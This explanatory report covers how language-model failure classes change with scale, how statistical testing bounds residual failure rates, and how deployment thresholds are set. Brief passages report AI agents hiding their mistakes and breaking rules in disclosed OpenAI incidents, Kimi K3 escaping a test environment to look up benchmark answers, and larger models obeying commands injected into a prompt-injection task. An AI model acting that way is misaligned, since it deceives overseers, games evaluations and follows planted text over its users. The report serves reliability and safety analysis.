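| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

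If every solved task counts as a failure to prevent misuse, the data cuts had an FEF of only about 0.10. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as fixing it, so a model that keeps its coding skills probably keeps much of its hacking ability.

Cutting material on cyberattacks may also have had less effect because it was done only in later training. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. If K3's original training included such material, cutting it later would not have erased what the model had already learned.

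Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what was already available, not to bring the score to zero. The cuts brought the score below that of DeepSeek's model. However, anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material.

The same upgrade reduced another kind of failure. On Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro.

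### Failures that need a capable model

Some failures can't occur until a model is good enough at something else. In Prompt Injection, one of the contest's winning tasks, the model must capitalize or repeat sentences and ignore any commands in them, such as a command to list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models couldn't do the basic task. Performance improved until training compute reached about 10^21 operations and then got worse, because larger models began to obey the commands. Similarly, GPT-5.1 followed some wrong hints that GPT-3.5 couldn't use because the problems were too hard for it.

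Longer reasoning at run time has caused new failures. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two items in questions that included irrelevant numbers. In one question, the user has a board game and a video game, a friend says that the total is probably even and below 38, and there is a 13% chance that the games are imported. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2 when it didn't reason first. After long reasoning, it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

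Across 2,500 such questions, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95%, so longer reasoning doesn't always cause this problem.

The most serious new failures involve agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, mostly from May and June. The last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but months passed before it discovered or disclosed them. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes six cases from September, which included models that hid their mistakes and broke rules.

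Such failures require both tools and the skill to use them, so a small model with the same tools might never get far enough to cause harm. Constantin reports a similar case outside OpenAI, in which Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

These 19 cases don't give a failure rate without a count of the tasks the agents performed, and the number of cases depends partly on what OpenAI chooses to publish. The September cases were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

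### What users report from one version to the next

Reports from users show how the mix of failures changes between model versions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 failures that people reported while running or fine-tuning DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own equipment, all before late April 2025. In 61% of the failures the program crashed, often because of incompatible software or wrong settings, so most of the failures were not errors of judgment by a model.

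The total number of reports fell by 68% between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The table shows the change for every 100 reports about Llama 2, calculated from that figure and the published percentages. The rows don't add up to the total because symptoms and causes are two ways of sorting the same reports.

| Type of report | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 32 |
| Symptom: crash | 81 | 20 |
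| Symptom: incorrect output or behavior | 14 | 9 |
| Cause: user's settings or usage | 27 | 4 |
| Cause: defect in the software | 5 | 8 |

Llama 3 had about a third fewer reports of incorrect output, but their share of all reports rose from 14% to 29% because crash reports fell faster. Software defects are the only group in the table whose reports increased in number. Yu and colleagues think that users who no longer struggled with settings got far enough to find deeper bugs.

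These figures are not failure rates. The two versions may have had different numbers of users, and people had less time to report problems with Llama 3.

The study also compares these failures with those of older deep learning software. Users of older systems often built their own networks and connected layers whose sizes didn't match. That failure has become much rarer because most people now download a finished network. But new practices have brought new failures. For example, people use quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision, to run large models on cheaper hardware. Quantization and related numerical problems caused 66 of the 705 failures.

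### How broadly to define a class

Whether scale has removed any failure class depends heavily on how broadly people define the classes. A narrow class such as "wrong answers to modus tollens questions" may already be gone from the best models, but a broad one such as "false statements" will last until models are never wrong. People can therefore support either answer by choosing classes that suit it.

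Whether a failure class is new also depends on how classes are defined. An agent's hiding of a mistake could be classified as a false statement, which is an old kind of failure, or as evading supervision, which sounds like a new one.

Researchers can get a meaningful answer, though not a simple yes or no, if they define the failure classes before they see the results. The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, for example, existed before anyone ran them on PaLM. The largest PaLM model still failed at least 9% of the time on each of the ten tasks scored by accuracy. Three years later, newer models had almost stopped failing on a few of them. No published result shows that scale has removed a class as broad as hallucination, sycophancy or jailbreaks.

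Another approach, used by Arbuzov and colleagues, is to define failure modes by their fixes, so that a failure belongs to a new mode if the fixes for earlier modes don't cover it. A Python interpreter can correct slips in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, lists and dates, so these five might count as one mode. This definition is useful to a developer deciding what to build, but it makes the number of modes depend on which fixes people have invented.

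How broadly to define a failure class also depends on what the user needs. An accountant benefits if arithmetic errors disappear, even if the model still invents book titles.

### A finite list of failures for a fixed use

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible use of language models, but that a developer can list and fix most of the failures in one well-defined use.

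The proof of the first claim assumes an endless series of failures, each of which needs a fix that no finite set of earlier fixes provides. It follows almost immediately that no finite set of fixes covers them all. The logic is sound, but the paper doesn't prove that language models satisfy the assumption. It is plausible that they do, since people keep connecting models to new tools and giving them new jobs.

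This result is about covering every failure mode and doesn't imply a high failure rate, because infinitely many modes could together cause only one failure in a billion answers.

The second claim applies to what the paper calls a patch, a use with a fixed mix of tasks, formats, users, information sources and rules over a fixed period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is one patch, and reviewing contracts from several is another. Within a patch, the paper assumes that the number of failure modes found after T observed failures is at most

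A + σ ln T,

until the list is complete. A and σ are constants for the patch. The paper uses a σ of about 1.85 for planning. If discovery keeps pace with this limit, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. The pattern is the same as in weapons testing.

The evidence for this formula is thin. One of its main sources is ErrorAtlas, a study that sorted at least 10,000 failures from 83 models into 17 categories. Dividing 17 by the natural logarithm of 10,000 gives 1.85, but this calculation assumes the formula is right. A test of the formula would track how many modes appear as failures accumulate within one patch. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published such a test.

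A short list of categories also doesn't show that there are few mechanisms. In tests on short programming problems, two types of error made up 86% of failures across 14 models. Python raises one of them, AssertionError, when a program fails a check, so almost any mistake in the program's logic could cause it. The paper includes the caveat that published categories are only a rough guide to the underlying modes, but its estimates still rely on them.

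The paper estimates how many fixes a developer needs by assuming that fixing the m most common of C modes removes a share ln m / ln C of the failures at difficult decisions. With 17 modes, five perfect fixes would remove 57% of these failures and ten would remove 81%. At the historical mean fix effectiveness factor (FEF) of 0.70 for weapons, ten fixes would remove about 57%.

Long tasks need much better coverage, because a failure at any one of many difficult decisions can spoil the result.

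The argument is most convincing for narrow, stable work, such as extracting dates from standard invoices. Arbuzov and colleagues say it remains untested for agents. It also fits jailbreaks poorly, because attackers look for unusual inputs.

The definition of a patch also leaves out the model. Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that different models fail in similar ways, but the Llama reports show that the mix of failures can change considerably from one version to the next. A developer who upgrades to a larger model would have to check the list again, even if the work stayed the same.

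## What testing can show about the failures that remain

Even a very low failure rate per step can make an AI agent fail most long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, and a single failure ruins the task. It will then fail a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1,000). Testers need thousands of trials to confirm that a failure rate is this low. Confirming the rates expected of critical aircraft software would take more than a century, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

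### Small failure rates over long tasks

The agent would have to fail only about once in 100,000 steps to complete 99% of its 1,000-step tasks, a hundredfold improvement. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of model scale, that improvement would take 10,000 times the scale.

The steps of real tasks are seldom independent, so an agent may complete more or fewer tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose one task in ten is so hard that the agent fails ten times per 1,000 steps, while it never fails on the others. It averages one failure per 1,000 steps, but completes about 90% of its 1,000-step tasks instead of the predicted 37%, because the failures fall in the same few tasks. An agent also does better than predicted if it corrects its own mistakes, and worse if its risk of failure rises as the task goes on.

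Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how often nine models succeeded at four kinds of artificial task as the tasks got longer. In the most realistic kind, the agent follows a hidden chain of points and must inspect each one with a tool to find the next. The table shows the share of these tasks that five of the models completed.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
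| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models did far better than the smaller ones on eight-step tasks, but that advantage was gone at 16 steps. The published figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials for each, so small differences mean little. But Qwen2.5-72B fell from completing 87% of eight-step tasks to 13% of 16-step tasks. If its risk of failure per step were constant, it would have completed about 75% of the 16-step tasks.

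Across the study's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this to mean that the risk of an error rises during a run. But the agents rarely recovered from an error, so many later steps would have been wrong even if the risk of a first error had stayed constant.

The study's forecasts for longer tasks are unreliable. It projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Most of the models also date from 2024, and the length of tasks agents can complete has grown quickly since then. The collapse within 16 steps is therefore a poor guide to current agents, though they may decline in the same way on longer tasks.

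### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may always fail on the same tenth of them, or it may have a 10% chance of failing on any of them. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish the two. If the agent always fails on the same tasks, testers can find them and avoid assigning them to it. If the failures are random, the agent may fail in use on a task it completed in testing.

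To measure the difference, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* had 15 models attempt each task five times. Its consistency score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks scores 1, and one with a 10% chance of failing on every task scores 0.64, although both are 90% accurate.

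Consistency was low for all the models, and small ones were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between attempts. Larger models were generally better at following rules and at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded. The models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

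Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors in a similar way, using the equation

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. In one study, researchers usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and calculated the share of the error that came from variance. In every leading model and task they measured, this share rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

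In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share of error from variance fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even as total error falls. If a larger model cuts the repeated part of the error from 40 to 5 and the varying part from 10 to 5, total error falls by 80% while the share from variance rises from 20% to 50%. The two parts then behave like two failure modes with different scaling exponents.

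Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the part of the error that varies between answers. With one model, Hägele and colleagues found that this variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias didn't change. Averaging is harder for an agent, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

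(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up.

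The less often a model fails, the more testing it takes to show that. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials without a failure. If a small model and a large one both pass 3,000 trials without failing, the limit is the same for both, so the result can't show whether scaling removed the failure, made it rarer or did nothing.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If an automated grader misses 24% of them, as the one in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests did, the limit rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n. Trials that resemble one another also provide less evidence. For example, testers might make 3,000 trials by wording each of 300 questions in ten ways. If the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test provides only as much evidence as 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations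 can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

A good record with earlier models adds only modest evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had met its reliability target in all n of its previous projects. If an assessor has no other grounds for confidence, the probability that the next project will also succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After five successes, the estimated chance that the next project misses its target is one in seven. The calculation assumes that the projects are alike, but a new generation of language model may differ a great deal from the last.

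### Demonstration tests

A system passes a demonstration test if it fails no more than a set number of times in a set number of trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) defines the consumer's risk as the chance that the test accepts a bad system, and the producer's risk as the chance that it rejects a good one.

The table shows tests for a requirement of at most 1 failure in 1,000 trials. A system exactly at that limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test. The last two columns give the chance that a better system fails the test.

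| Failures allowed | Trials | Producer's risk if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Producer's risk if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 61% | 3% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 54% | 1% |

A system that is twice as good as required will probably fail any of these tests. A developer can reduce that risk by running more trials or by building a system that far exceeds the requirement, as weapons planners try to do.

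Repeated attempts weaken the test. If a developer tests a model at the limit three times, making trivial changes between tests, the chance of passing at least once rises from 5% to about 14%. Testers can prevent this by counting the results of all the attempts, or by making later tests harder to pass.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

The best-known arguments about the limits of testing concern aircraft. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. To see one failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

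This requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that under a similar requirement, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Reliability growth models don't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experiment in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. According to the fitted curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes the curve holds at failure rates far below any in the data.

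Engineers can also run several programs that do the same job and use the majority output. If each of three programs fails once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written programs and a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

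The same problem arises when developers use one language model to check another. If each misses one error in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow, so a larger checker might add less protection than its failure rate suggests.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines the evidence from a test with what an observer believed beforehand. In their example, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. To have that much confidence after a clean test, the observer must have been almost as confident before it. A good development process and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but still not this much. Testing must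 also start over after any fix or retraining, because it takes another long run without failures to show that the change introduced no new fault.

### Replies to the 1993 arguments

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that testers can run much faster than people use them. Suppose testing one input takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second in use would need more than a million years of testing to meet the aircraft requirement, but one that receives a single input a month would need only 16 days.

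Chatbots partly fit this exception because developers can run many copies at once. Three million answers without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million. Generating that many is feasible, but judging them is harder. FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, and at that rate people would have to review about 69,000 false alarms.

Computers have also become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and agreed that simulation now allows far more testing. They thought the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is correct.

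They also rejected a common reading of their paper, that no one can ever show that a failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing people will pay for. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

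Littlewood and Strigini argue that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful, because people can then decide openly whether to accept the risk. They disagree with some experts who object to giving probabilities for design faults because they think it wastes effort and encourages self-deception. They also disagree with others who accept that testing can't show a failure rate of one in a billion and conclude that regulators were right to certify software without such evidence.

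A more constructive reply is to argue that part of the system has no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the design of a system can make its reliability easier to calculate. One such design pairs a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may be perfect. If either can prevent an accident alone, then

chance of an accident ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the backup is imperfect.

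Suppose testing shows that the main system fails in 1 of every 10,000 emergencies, and a proof and other checks leave a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup contains a fault. Multiplying these probabilities puts the chance of an accident in an emergency at no more than 1 in 10 million, although nobody has run close to 10 million tests. The multiplication is valid only if an assessor's doubts about the main system are unrelated to their doubts about the backup.

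A developer could put a short program between an AI agent and a bank account to block large payments. A proof that the program works would support a much stronger claim than testing the agent could. But the proof would cover only large payments, and nobody can write a comparable program to block all false statements.

### Failure modes that testing has not revealed

Testers can estimate the combined rate of failure modes they have never seen from the modes that have appeared exactly once. If a mode causes failures at a rate of λ per trial, its chance of not appearing in T trials is about e^(−λT). Its chance of appearing exactly once is about λT × e^(−λT). Adding these up over all the modes gives

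combined rate of unseen modes ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / T.

Testers can estimate how often unseen failure modes occur the way a naturalist estimates the chance of finding a new species, by counting the kinds seen only once. Suppose they run an agent on 10,000 tasks, see 60 failures and sort them into 15 modes, six of which appear once. Those six give an estimate of about 0.6 failures per 1,000 tasks from unseen modes. The total failure rate is 6 per 1,000, so the next failure has about a 10% chance of coming from a new mode. Even if developers fixed all 15 known modes perfectly, they should expect about 0.6 failures per 1,000 tasks to remain.

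Crow's projection for weapons estimates the same quantity from the times when modes first appear. Both methods require testers to decide which failures share a mode, which is largely guesswork for language models. Testers who treated each of the 60 failures as a separate mode would estimate that every future failure will belong to a new mode, while testers who sorted them into three broad classes might estimate that none will.

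The estimate can also be falsely reassuring after a short test. If testers see no failures, the estimate is zero because no failure mode has appeared exactly once, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. The estimate also weights every failure equally, so it can't show whether the unseen modes are trivial or catastrophic.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one harmless answer in a test doesn't show that the model always answers safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and counted how many requests produced a harmful answer, first with one answer per request and then with 10,000.

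| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger Llama model appears about ten times safer than the smaller one when each gives one answer per request, but when each gives 10,000, both produce at least one harmful answer to most of the requests. This failure seems to have become rarer without disappearing, though the models come from different releases and differ in more than size.

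Errors by the automated grader could explain part of the increase. If the grader flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that false alarms aren't that common for every model, but they could still affect the results.

Angell and colleagues also developed a method that requires access to the model's weights but estimates these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no harmful ones. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly change the probability. The worst of 25 rewordings of one request raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from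 about one in a million to 19%.

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to try to predict the highest probability of an unwanted behavior among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They measured this probability for each request in the sample and used only the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise in a straight line as the number of requests grows, so the researchers extended the line to the larger number.

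In tests on dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest risk 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The average error in the main set of forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, though most forecasts were much closer. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so an error of this size often made little practical difference. But a developer who has to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-50,000 risk would need a better forecast.

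Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets of requests at most about 1,000 times as large as the sample, while a popular service may receive billions of requests a day. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the sample. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would break that assumption, and ordinary users might too if they find new uses for the model.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

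Whether test inputs need to resemble real use depends on the purpose of the test. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. He compares the two to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor may have a learner repeat a difficult maneuver 20 times, but an examiner wants to see how the learner drives on ordinary roads.

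A high failure rate in debug testing may therefore be compatible with good reliability. Suppose hard questions make up half of a test but only 1% of actual use, and a model fails on 20% of the hard questions and 0.1% of the easy ones. It fails about 10% of the test. In use, its failure rate would be

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%.

Testers can estimate reliability from a deliberately difficult test if they reweight the results to match actual use. They need to know how common each kind of input is, and the test has to include every kind that matters, because reweighting can't supply results for inputs the test left out.

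Benchmarks are usually closer to debug testing. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions to reveal differences between models, and people soon stop using a benchmark that every model passes. According to Zhao, a benchmark result can support a claim about reliability only if it has a clear definition of failure, a justified link between the test questions and actual use, and a calculation of the uncertainty. Most published scores lack at least one of these.

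A test can record failures that are really mistakes in its answer key. This happened with some of the failures in τ-bench, a customer service test. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that agents' accuracy rose considerably when only the other 26 were used.

Long conversations and agents need their own tests. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimates the chance that a model will complete a series of future tasks without failing, but it assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the others. An agent that keeps notes or changes files breaks this assumption, because a mistake in one task can cause failures in the next. To estimate its reliability, testers have to count each whole session as one trial, and a test with 3,000 questions may contain only a few dozen sessions.

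## Using residual failure rates to set deployment thresholds

Testing can't show that a model will never fail, so anyone deciding whether to release one has to choose how much failure to accept. A deployment threshold sets that limit in advance. Weapons programs and makers of industrial safety equipment have long used numerical failure rates for this purpose, but the main rules for advanced AI rarely do. Most list dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards and leave people to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

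### What a usable threshold specifies

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. A threshold needs these too, as well as a level of severity. For an AI agent that handles refunds, a company might write:

*In at most 1 of every 10,000 requests may the agent pay out more than $500 that the company does not owe. Testers must show this with 95% confidence on requests sampled from the past month, for the current model with its present prompt and tools.*

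By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 sampled requests without such a payment to show that the agent meets the threshold. The threshold doesn't limit total damage, which also depends on the number of requests. At a million requests a year, an agent exactly at the limit would make about 100 of these payments, so the company might want an annual cap as well.

Whether a system passes can depend on the definition of failure. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, but they would count it as a success when an agent noticed that it lacked information and asked a human. A company that counted every unfinished request as a failure might reject an agent that did this.

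The threshold specifies a version because test evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend listing in advance the changes that require a new test.

Vague requirements are common even in defense. According to the National Research Council, a requirement is measurable if it is based on an objective metric, and testable if a test can distinguish systems that meet it from systems that don't. The council's panel knew of weapons requirements that were neither. A requirement such as "The agent should rarely make serious mistakes" would also be neither measurable nor testable.

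### Why the total failure rate is not enough

Consider two invented models. A minor failure costs 1 unit of harm and a severe one costs 1,000.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 4 | 1 |
| Severe failures | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All failures | 4.02 | 1.02 |
| Harm from minor failures | 4 | 1 |
| Harm from severe failures | 20 | 20 |
| Total expected harm | 24 | 21 |

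Model B fails 75% less often than Model A, but its expected harm is only an eighth lower. Halving Model A's severe failures would have cut the harm to 14, a larger reduction than removing all of its minor failures. If a company gives Model B twice as many tasks as Model A because it fails less often, total harm will be 75% higher than with Model A.

If Model A and Model B each fail severely about once in 50,000 tasks, an ordinary test of 10,000 tasks would probably not reveal it. The test would find about 40 minor failures in Model A and about 10 in Model B, but each model would have an 82% chance of showing no severe failures. To show that severe failures are rarer than 1 in 50,000, testers would need about 150,000 tasks without one.

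The harm values assigned to failures are the least certain numbers in the calculation. If a severe failure counts as 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, expected harm falls only from 204 to 201. Some people would also object to measuring a death and a wrong date on the same scale. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids much of this problem, because nobody then has to decide exactly how many wrong dates equal a death.

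### Milestone thresholds in weapons programs

Weapons programs check reliability at several points before the final decision. A milestone threshold, which the Department of Defense also calls an exit criterion, is the reliability a system must exceed to enter the next phase of testing. Analysts set it below the value on the planned growth curve because a sound program can do poorly in a short test by chance. The National Research Council likewise says a threshold needs a buffer that reflects the sample size.

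Suppose the plan calls for a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50 hours at a milestone, and the test lasts 500 hours. A program on plan would have 10 failures on average. If the threshold is set to stop any program with 16 or more failures, a measured MTBF of about 31 hours or less, it will wrongly stop a program on plan about 5% of the time. It will catch a program at half the planned MTBF 84% of the time, but one with an MTBF of 35 hours only 36% of the time. A longer test would allow a threshold closer to the planned MTBF.

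Planners also set the final reliability goal at 60% to 80% of the growth potential, which is the best reliability that the planned fixes could achieve.

A threshold has little effect if the people who might miss it can also lower it. The panel recommended that no one below a military service's acquisition authority approve changes to a reliability requirement, and that this official weigh the effects on missions and lifetime costs. It also warned that programs sometimes start with optimistic requirements to win early support, which makes them more likely to ask for looser ones later.

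Someone must also be willing to stop a program that misses its thresholds, and the Pentagon has often put such systems into full production anyway. The National Research Council found signs that some acquisition staff treated poor reliability as a problem they could solve with more maintenance or faster delivery of spare parts. An AI company could make the same mistake by hiring more people to correct its model's answers.

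### When a requirement lies above the ceiling

If a requirement is higher than the growth potential, more of the same improvement can't meet it. The system described earlier, with an initial MTBF of 100 hours and a ceiling of 299 hours, could not meet a requirement of 350 hours however long the program tested it.

Raising the average fix effectiveness factor from 0.70 to 0.82 would lift the ceiling to about 450 hours, and the requirement would then be 77% of the ceiling. A redesign that raised the initial MTBF to 150 hours would have almost the same effect. Otherwise the military has to accept a lower requirement or cancel the system.

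Scale has a similar limit wherever a failure mode doesn't respond to it. In the invented example of three failure modes, one stayed at 10 failures per 1,000 tasks at every scale, so no model in that series could meet a requirement of 5 per 1,000. If post-training removed 70% of the failures in the flat mode, a model could meet the requirement in principle, but only at about 900,000 times the original scale, because the mode that falls as S^(−0.2) shrinks so slowly. If post-training also removed 70% of the failures in that mode, the model would need a little over 10,000 times the original scale.

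Developers rarely know these exponents, but they can check whether the rate of one class of failure has stopped falling while the total failure rate still falls. If it has, and that class's current rate alone exceeds the limit, paying for a bigger model is probably a mistake.

### Safety integrity levels and human drivers

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep plants and machinery safe, such as a controller that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels. The middle column below applies to systems that rarely have to act, and the last column applies to systems that work constantly.

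| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^(−7) to 10^(−6) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−9) to 10^(−8) |

Engineers calculate how often a controller may fail from how much harm is acceptable. If pressure gets too high once a year and the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the controller may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires level 3.

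The numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For design errors, including all software errors, the standard prescribes development and checking methods that get stricter at each level. Even the best-known numerical scheme therefore relies on these methods where testing is weakest. A language model would fit the scheme badly, since nobody can review its parameters the way they would review a program. A designer would more likely assign the level to a simple program that can block the model's actions.

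Self-driving cars have a different benchmark, the human driver. Roughly 1.2 people have died per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads in recent years. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. If each death counted as one dangerous failure, a car exactly as safe as the average driver would fall in level 2.

By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least that safe. Minor crashes are more frequent, so the company could measure their rate sooner, but as with Models A and B, fewer minor failures don't guarantee fewer severe ones.

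When a company compares its robotaxi with human drivers, the result depends on which drivers it chooses. The national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads. A robotaxi that drives on slow city streets could beat that average and still be less safe than a sober person driving a new car on the same streets.

### What AI companies' frameworks use

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared AI companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. These policies deal with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Ordinary hallucination and sycophancy largely fall under other rules.

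Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer to publish a policy based on capability thresholds. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For a model that reaches it, the policy recommends that any developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would probably need to show that the safeguards are hard to reliably get around with jailbreaks, but the policy doesn't set a maximum jailbreak rate.

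The numbers in the policy measure capability. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include such automation. The chief executive and a designated officer ultimately decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

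Anthropic has tried to be more quantitative. An early version of its policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin measured in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence using its methods. In February 2026 it said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

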